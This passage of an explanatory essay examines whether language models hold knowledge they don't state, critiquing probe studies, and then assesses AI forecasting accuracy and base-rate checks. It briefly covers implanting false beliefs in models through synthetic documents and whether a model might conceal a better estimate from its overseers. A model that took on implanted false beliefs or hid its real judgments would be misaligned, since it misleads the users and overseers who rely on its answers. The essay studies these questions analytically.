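| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them puts the right answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by its probability of calling them correct does so in five, and ranking them by the probe's score does so in all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

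Asking a model to check an answer revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer, for all three models and every type of question. So some knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to name an answer appears when it only has to judge one. The probe found just 14% more knowledge than the best of these outward measures for Llama-3-8B, but 57% more for Gemma-2-9B.

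The hidden knowledge was hard to use. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest out of 1,000 generated answers raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the lists that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%. The models could often recognise an answer that they had almost no chance of generating.

These results support the premise that a model can hold a fact it doesn't state, but they don't address the argument about uncombined parts. Every question asked for a single fact (a spouse, an author, a manufacturer or a record label), so there was nothing to combine. The probe also read the activations after the model had received the possible answer, so it shows that the model can recognize a fact, but not that it would recall the fact while judging something else. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that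 their definition of knowledge ignores related facts, so a model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

### What does a probe score of 98% mean?

*Interpretability without actionability* looks for hidden knowledge in a practical judgment about whether a medical case is hazardous. The study compares the probe's score of 98.2% with the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen 2.5 7B's answers caught, but the probe's score is an AUROC, not the share of hazards it caught.

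AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

A detection rate also depends on the score threshold for flagging a case, so the 53-point difference between the probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate doesn't measure the gap between what the model knows and what it acts on. With a high threshold, the probe itself might catch just 45% of the hazards, and its AUROC would still be 98.2%. A model that called every case hazardous would catch all of them, and the same subtraction would give a gap of −1.8 points, wrongly implying that the model acted on more than it knew.

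Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly at its best layer, while the model answered 281 of the 400 (70%) correctly. This comparison halves the gap to 26 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the answers were scored. A hazard counted as caught only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor". The model often used wording that wasn't on the list, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

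The probe may also have been detecting something other than danger, such as a text's source or vocabulary. Of the 200 cases written by a physician, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages from patient encounters. A classifier that identified only the source of each text would therefore be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did better, but its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. Vocabulary alone might explain much of that score. The study doesn't report how well the probe ranked cases within each source or compare it with a classifier trained directly on the words.

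### Correcting answers from inside

The same study tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing its activations. If the model had judged a case hazardous but failed to act on that judgment, strengthening the right internal signal might make it act.

The most successful method added the average difference between the activations for caught and missed hazards. At its highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. At a lower strength, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones. Another method amplified 20 features associated with hazards and had no effect on any case. In a second model, Steerling-8B, which is built to route its computation through named medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts was no better than changing random ones.

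Even the best result may look better than it is. The researchers calculated the average difference from the same cases they then tried to correct. They also measured the effects only on hazardous cases, so the figures don't show whether the change made the model raise more false alarms.

*Interpretability without actionability* concludes that the model knows about nearly all the hazards and that current tools can't get it to act on this knowledge. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that the probe mostly detected vocabulary and writing style. In that case, the model had no hidden judgment to act on, and strengthening the signal would probably not help much. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because a failed correction could mean either that the information doesn't affect the answer or that the method is too crude.

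### Detecting an error without drawing the conclusion

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly changed the result of an earlier step, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 98% in every model. Yet none of the models that answered without a chain of thought expressed doubt in any of its 258 answers.

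The same probe couldn't predict which altered problems the model would get wrong but would otherwise have got right. Its AUROC was 47–53%, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues describe this as the model knowing about the error but not saying so.

That description goes further than the evidence. With activations averaged across the whole prompt, the probe's AUROC was already about 91% at the layer that represents each word separately, before the model has compared any of the numbers. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be which numbers appear in the text, and recognising an odd-looking number is different from knowing that a calculation is wrong. But a probe trained on four kinds of error could detect the fifth with an AUROC above 91%, so it hadn't just memorised the marks of each kind.

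The probe's failure to predict wrong answers is also less surprising than it sounds, because the probe was trained to detect whether a problem contained an error, and every problem in this comparison contained one. The models also solved only 23–31% of the original problems, so there were few right answers that an altered step could have made wrong. A better test would be to train a second probe to predict whether the model answers correctly.

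Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the previous step. The probe then flagged only 32–39% of the problems, down from 96–100%, but accuracy hardly improved. The researchers therefore say that the information is present in the activations but may not cause the wrong answers.

The model may have the relevant pieces of information without having combined them. To notice that its final answer will be wrong, it has to connect the altered number with the calculation that should have produced it. A probe that detects the number doesn't show that the model has made that connection.

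### Could the probe do the combining itself?

A probe may even produce a judgment that the model never made. Bayes' rule becomes an addition when one takes logarithms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log diagnosticity

For Adam, the prior odds of 3 to 97 have a natural logarithm of −3.48, and the diagnosticity of four has a logarithm of 1.39. Their sum is −2.09, which corresponds to a probability of 11%.

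The simplest kind of probe takes a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a model holds the two logarithms separately and never adds them. A probe trained on the correct probabilities for many students would learn to add them, and would give 11% for Adam. This would look like proof that the model had reached the right judgment, but the probe would have done the addition. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find.

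Researchers usually choose simple probes because a complicated probe can solve the task on its own. But even the simplest probe can do the calculation for base rates.

One test would be to train the probe only on students from fields of the same size. The base rate would then stay constant during training, so the probe couldn't learn to add it. If the probe's estimates still changed correctly for fields of other sizes, it would probably be reading a judgment in which the model had already combined the base rate with the diagnosticity. If they didn't change, the result would be less conclusive, because the probe might have picked up only the diagnosticity while a combined judgment existed elsewhere in the model.

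A successful test would still not show whether the model uses that judgment. Christiano and colleagues' condition requires both that something in the model tracks the fact and that this helps the model do its task. A probe can provide evidence only for the first requirement. Testing the second takes an intervention like the one by Tiwari and colleagues, who found that the components that mattered mainly to a truth probe had little effect on the model's answers.

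### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also give a model a new fact and check how widely the model applies it. Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using false facts so that the model couldn't already have learned them. They tested whether the model applied a fact to questions several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact in the same way as its ordinary knowledge.

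Stating the fact in the prompt or editing the weights gave shallow results by these measures. Training the model on many generated documents that presented the fact as true often worked much better, and the model then used the fact in related judgments much as it used what it already knew. This training worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Those facts were easier to dislodge, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

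A model can learn a fact in a form it can only repeat, or in a form it can also apply to other questions. Asking for the fact directly doesn't show which form the model learned. The form probably depends on how the training text presents the fact. Documents written as though something were true also describe its consequences, whereas the models that failed to combine invented facts about marriages and birthplaces had usually been trained on text that stated each fact on its own.

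Implanting facts would also let researchers vary a base rate that the model must supply itself. They could train one copy of a model on documents that put the share of students in Adam's field at 3%, and another copy on documents that put it at 30%. The documents should give the figure without discussing any individual student, or the models could learn the judgments directly. If each copy stated its own figure when asked, but both gave Adam the same probability, that would show that they know the base rate but don't apply it.

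### Where interpretability tools stand

Tools that read a model's activations are useful but still limited. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

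Anthropic made this change partly because models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the argument about uncombined parts for the newest models, because if they combine more facts internally, they will more often contain a finished judgment that a tool could find. As Lindsey argues, such tools also become more urgent, because less of the reasoning will appear in the text.

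One such tool, Anthropic's J-lens, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version was better at finding the intermediate results models use in their reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary. In the question about which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, the intermediate result is 86.

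A tool like this could help separate the possible causes of a bad judgment. Researchers could look for anything related to the size of Adam's field while a model was judging him. If they found nothing, the model had probably failed to recall the size, though the tool might also have missed it. If they found the size but changing it had no effect on the answer, the model had recalled the fact but not used it. The two findings would suggest different remedies, though neither would reveal a correct probability for Adam.

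### What can one conclude from a correct answer?

A correct answer to a direct question shows that a model can produce the fact when asked that way. If it answers correctly repeatedly and across different wordings, it probably isn't guessing, and a later bad judgment is unlikely to come from not knowing the fact. The model may then only need to be told to write the fact down and calculate with it, whereas a model that lacked the fact would need to be given it.

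A correct answer to a question about a fact doesn't show that the model will recall the fact when the question is about something else, or that it will give the fact the right weight. Finding that out requires testing the judgment itself, preferably by changing the fact and checking whether the judgment changes by the right amount. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, since Gemma-2-9B could recognise the maker of the Volvo B58 but would almost never have named it.

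GPT-4o's correct answer about enrolment conflicts with its estimate for Adam, but this isn't evidence that the model was concealing a better estimate. It could have answered the enrolment question correctly without ever working out a better estimate for Adam. Someone who suspects dishonesty would need evidence that the better estimate existed and influenced what the model did, as the thief's plan influences the footage that the predictor foresees.

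## How far should model forecasts be trusted?

Researchers can judge a forecast by comparing it with what happened, without establishing what the model knew when it made the forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

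The best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. ForecastBench compares these systems with superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The margins of error are wide, so the systems could still be somewhat better or worse than the superforecasters.

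Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which apply a template to published statistics. One example is whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

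The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. But in the summer, four professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so most bots forecast much worse than the best ones.

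De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in late August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) raises the main objections to the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It points out that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the two years since then, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable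 over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus contest largely answers this objection, because its professionals make new forecasts each season on the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin. The professionals did lead by that much up to mid-2025, but not in spring or summer 2026.

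The other objection is that AI systems may be copying market forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, which is in effect the crowd's probability. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. But this is only one decision, and a forecaster who is always certain will look good whenever the likely outcome occurs.

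The superforecasters saw the prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
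| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised the baseline models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it exactly. Cassi scored higher than it could have by copying the price. The price forecasters see is ten days old, so a system could beat it without any insight by looking up the current price, but that would score only 72.3.

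It is less certain that Cassi's system improves on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck may have helped to select it.

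When models can't see prices, they do worse than the market. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, gave 12 models dated news articles and a tool for running code, and asked them about 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. All 12 were less accurate than the market prices of the time. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. (Most of these questions had more than two possible outcomes, which makes the scores higher than ForecastBench's.)

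### How does this fit with base-rate neglect?

Systems built on language models forecast well, even though GPT-4o put Adam's chance of being in a tiny field at 70%. The studies that found base-rate neglect tested models from 2024, without search tools, and often asked only for a number. Cassi's system, by contrast, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final one. This gives the system many opportunities to look up how often similar things have happened and write the figure down, so that no model has to recall it while thinking about something else.

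A system can also account for the base rate without calculating it, by staying near the market price. In 2025, the market gave the football club Nice a 1% chance of winning the French league, and that price already reflected how rarely clubs like Nice win it.

Using base rates also improves forecasts on many questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a baseline that used no language model. For dataset questions, it forecast the share of similar questions that had turned out "yes". This was 0% for tenfold spikes in armed conflict, 1% for whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, and 58% for share prices. The baseline's Brier Index was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for an earlier version of Cassi's system and 62.7 for Murphy's own agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The baseline's Brier score was 0.174 and the agent's was 0.139, so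 the baseline achieved about two-thirds of the agent's improvement over always answering 50%. The baseline may have benefited from hindsight, since Murphy says in one place that the rates came from earlier data and in another that they came from all of ForecastBench's questions.

A good Brier score also doesn't show that a system forecasts rare events well. Suppose a system gives a 10% probability to events that happen 1% of the time. That tenfold error would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance, but it adds only (0.10 − 0.01)², or 0.0081, to the average score on those questions. This is about half the superforecasters' margin over the market, and a few good forecasts elsewhere would make up for it.

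A forecasting system's record is weak evidence of how well the model inside it forecasts on its own. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given market prices, barely better than always answering 50%. In tests by Ye and colleagues, research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. The models' average score with tools improved from 0.670 early in an event's life to 0.606 near its end, while their forecasts without tools got no better as the event approached. A probability that a chatbot gives immediately is therefore not the kind of forecast measured at the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard.

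### Does it help to ask for the base rate first?

If models know base rates but don't use them, an instruction to start from the base rate should improve their forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models had no search tools and answered 100 ForecastBench questions about events in December 2024, which was after their training data ended.

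One prompt had the model start from how often similar events had happened and adjust that rate for the particular case. It lowered the Brier score by 0.011 compared with asking only for a probability. Another prompt, which used frequencies, lowered it by 0.014. Neither improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, which treated about 390 forecasts as independent even though they concerned the same 100 questions.

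A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, starting with a prior and updating it, made the forecasts clearly worse, by 0.030. It also made them more extreme, with an average distance from 50% of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt.

In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. Asking for the base rate and then for step-by-step reasoning left the Brier score unchanged to three decimal places.

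These results are weak evidence about whether the models neglected base rates, because the base rate is little help on some of the questions. One was whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December, for which the base rate is close to 50%. The average scores, between 0.208 and 0.227, suggest that the models mostly lacked information about what was going to happen, which an instruction can't supply.

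The harm from the Bayesian prompt is more surprising, since working through Bayes' rule fixed GPT-4o's answers about Jason, the professor. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing it. The tasks also differ, because the question about Jason stated the base rate and gave only one description to weigh. A forecaster has to decide which past events are similar, estimate how common the outcome was among them, and judge the strength of several pieces of evidence that may overlap. Bayes' rule multiplies these estimates together, so their errors can compound.

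Murphy's experiments support this explanation. Murphy's agent searches the web in up to ten steps and normally revises its probability at each step however it sees fit. For comparison, Murphy replaced this with an explicit calculation on 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it weren't. The estimated diagnosticity was:

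(first rating + 0.5) ÷ (second rating + 0.5)

For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give 2.4. A program then multiplied the odds by this number. Search results often repeat each other, so Murphy reduced each result's effect by raising its number to a power between 0 and 1.

The best version of this method had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the agent's own revisions and 63.1 for the starting probabilities with no evidence. Murphy chose the power that worked best on these same questions, which should have favoured the method. In the simplest version, that power was 0.05, which turns a diagnosticity of 2.4 into 1.05, so the ratings were unreliable enough that it was best to almost ignore them.

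Having the agent write down a probability at every step, with the evidence for and against, worked better. It raised the index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why it helped, though the two Gemini models' forecasts varied much less from run to run when they kept such notes.

### Can news make forecasts worse?

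A forecaster with no news can't do much better than the base rate, but news can draw attention away from it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mainly studied how planted articles can sway forecasts, but they also ran the same models on genuine news alone, using 500 resolved questions, of which 15% had turned out "yes". The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The last column gives the Brier score for answering every question with the model's average forecast, which is 0.15 × 0.85 + (average − 0.15)².

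| What the model received | Average forecast | Brier score | Score for always giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.160 |
| Up to ten articles | 49% | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Up to five articles and a prompt about base rates | 39% | 0.184 | 0.185 |

News made the forecasts much less accurate, mostly by raising them. The last two columns are nearly the same across the three conditions, so almost the whole difference in accuracy comes from how high the forecasts were on average. The model became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones: it gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't 72% of the time with news, compared with 71% without. But after reading about a possible event, it gave almost any event a higher probability.

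Journalists write about a possible bankruptcy or change of law whether or not it happens, so an article's existence is only weak evidence that it will happen. Lu and Zhang conclude that the model treated anything on the topic as strong evidence.

Answering 15%, the base rate, every time would have scored 0.127, better than the model in any condition. Nobody could have known the base rate in advance, but even a rough guess of 25% would have scored 0.138. The market scored 0.074, so much more could be known about these events than their base rate.

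For the last row, Lu and Zhang told the model that most such questions turn out "no", that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence for it, and that it should weigh base rates heavily. The score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but they also tightened the filter for articles. Forecasts rose with the number of articles, so fewer articles might have lowered them even without the new prompt. The prompt also came close to giving the model the base rate. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a reminder is enough to make a model use a base rate it already knows.

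Stronger models seem to handle news better. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions about events in the first half of 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets. With the snippets, GPT-5's right answers rose from 94 to 99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 95 to 92, DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 88 and GPT-4.1's from 99 to 94. Average accuracy across the models rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment. Each of the six subjects had only 25 questions, so these differences could easily be chance.

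GPT-5 was at least as accurate with news as without it in all six subjects. However, the study's Brier scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If the model answered "yes" exactly when it gave "yes" a probability above 50%, each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level. When the models answered "no", they probably often gave their confidence in that answer, which the study scored as the probability of "yes".

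News can make a model's forecast worse. One model was asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, it answered "no" with 85% confidence, citing precedent. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to reach that level, it answered "yes", which was wrong. The headlines reported only a possibility, and the model gave too little weight to how slowly such policies take effect.

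Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would close above 6,050 on a certain day. After reading news of near-record prices, a model raised its forecast from 34% to 54%, but the index didn't close above that level. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, but events given a 54% chance should fail to happen nearly half the time. They picked examples in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they can't show how often news misleads a model.

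### Correcting forecasts by source

If a system's forecasts are too high for one kind of question, someone can correct them afterwards without changing the model. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a line to the log odds of past forecasts. Murphy extended it with a separate adjustment for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics:

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b + adjustment for the source

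The number *a* makes all forecasts bolder or more cautious. Adding a constant to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which has the same effect as changing the base rate. Suppose a system usually forecasts 20% for a type of event that happens 10% of the time. Its odds of 1 to 4 should be 1 to 9, so the factor is 4/9. The same factor changes a forecast of 50% to 31%.

In early tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling with separate adjustments for each source raised the Brier Index by 1.8 points when the agent didn't see market prices and by 1.0 when it did. Ordinary Platt scaling raised it by 1.5 and 0.7, so the separate adjustments added only 0.3 points in both cases. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Putting each source's base rate in the agent's prompt had a negligible effect, apparently because the agent found better information by searching.

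That is some evidence that a strong model with good tools has little base-rate neglect left to correct, at least on average across a source. But this kind of correction can't detect when a system's forecasts are too high on questions with dramatic news and too low on dull ones, because the two errors cancel out.

### Do related forecasts agree?

Track records and corrections require many resolved questions. Someone with a single forecast can still check whether it is consistent with the model's other answers. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December.

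Questions with many rivals are especially useful for finding base-rate neglect. Given genuine news, Qwen2.5-7B gave Nice a 25% chance of winning the French league. If it gave each of the league's 18 clubs 25%, the total would be 450%, and even a user who knew nothing about football could see the error. A forecaster who judges by how plausible a story sounds is likely to fail this test, because Nice winning sounds just as plausible with two clubs as with 18. GPT-4 Turbo failed a similar test in 2024, when its probabilities for Adam's field added up to more than 100%.

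A model can make a similar mistake with deadlines. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and is equally likely in every month, it has about a 0.4% chance of happening in the next month. A model that answers 5% for both periods hasn't accounted for their different lengths.

A user can also check a forecast by splitting it on an event it depends on. Suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election, and a law a 50% chance of passing if the party wins and 10% if it loses. The law's overall chance of passing should be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. If the model gives 50% when asked directly, its answer may not account for the chance that the party loses.

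As in the paired tests, the user should ask each question more than once, each time in a new conversation. On one question, the forecasts from Murphy's agent had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, and with that much variation two answers could contradict each other by chance.

A model's forecasts should be consistent with each other, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 40% passes the simplest consistency check, even if the right probability for the event is 5%. De Neufville says AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, so the simplest checks will probably catch fewer mistakes than they used to.

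### How strong would the evidence have to be?

A user can test a forecast more directly by working out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. First, ask the model in a new conversation how often events of this kind happen, without mentioning the case in question. Then ask for the forecast in another conversation. Bayes' rule gives the diagnosticity that would take one to the other:

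implied diagnosticity = forecast odds ÷ base-rate odds

Suppose a model estimates that 5% of bills of a certain kind become law within the year, but gives one of them a 60% chance because a committee has approved it. The base-rate odds are 5/95, or 1 to 19, and the forecast odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The ratio of the forecast odds to the base-rate odds, called the implied diagnosticity, is 1.5 × 19 = 28.5. The forecast is therefore right only if committee approval is about 28.5 times as likely for a bill that will become law as for one that won't.

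The 60% forecast is easier to judge by counting bills. Of 1,000 bills, 50 become law and 950 don't. Suppose a committee had approved 40 of the 50 by this stage. For the forecast to be right, committees can have approved only about 27 of the other 950, since 40 out of 67 is about 60%. If they actually approved 200 of the 950, the chance is 40 out of 240, or 17%. The user can therefore check the forecast by looking up how many bills get through committee and then fail.

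The table gives the implied diagnosticity for other combinations.

| Base rate | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 42 | 149 | 891 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 8.1 | 28.5 | 171 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6 | 36 |

The forecast can be right even when the number is large. If enough legislators have publicly promised to vote for the bill, the evidence may well be 28 times more likely for a bill that will pass than for one that won't. But the user should be able to identify the strong evidence. If the model can cite only a few articles discussing the bill, 28 is far too high.

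The check can also catch forecasts that are too low. If 95% of such bills passed, and the model called the news encouraging but gave this bill an 80% chance, the implied diagnosticity would be 4 ÷ 19, or about 0.2, which means the model would be treating good news as evidence against the bill. GPT-4o's overcautious answer about Jason was a milder version of this mistake.

Users should ask for the base rate separately, without the details of the case. After reading about Adam, GPT-4o estimated the size of his field at several times the true figure, and a user who relied on that estimate would have found nothing wrong with the forecast. Kahneman's question to the curriculum expert worked because it was about other teams. Murphy's results suggest that asking the model for the diagnosticity itself is less reliable, so it is better to calculate it and then look for evidence.

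The hardest part is choosing the right group of past events. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent put the base rate below 1% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised its forecast to 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it, and finally lowered it to 28% because the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to redraw. The average forecast over five runs was 57%, and the name didn't appear in time.

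With a base rate of 1%, a forecast of 57% implies a diagnosticity of about 130, which looks like serious base-rate neglect. But most attempts to rename places lack the support of a presidential order and Google. If 40% of map sites adopt a new name within a few months of such an order, the implied diagnosticity is only about 2. The agent may have erred by asking how often names change instead of how often websites like this one update their maps. Users can't tell from this check which group is the right one to use, but they can see that the forecast depends on the choice.
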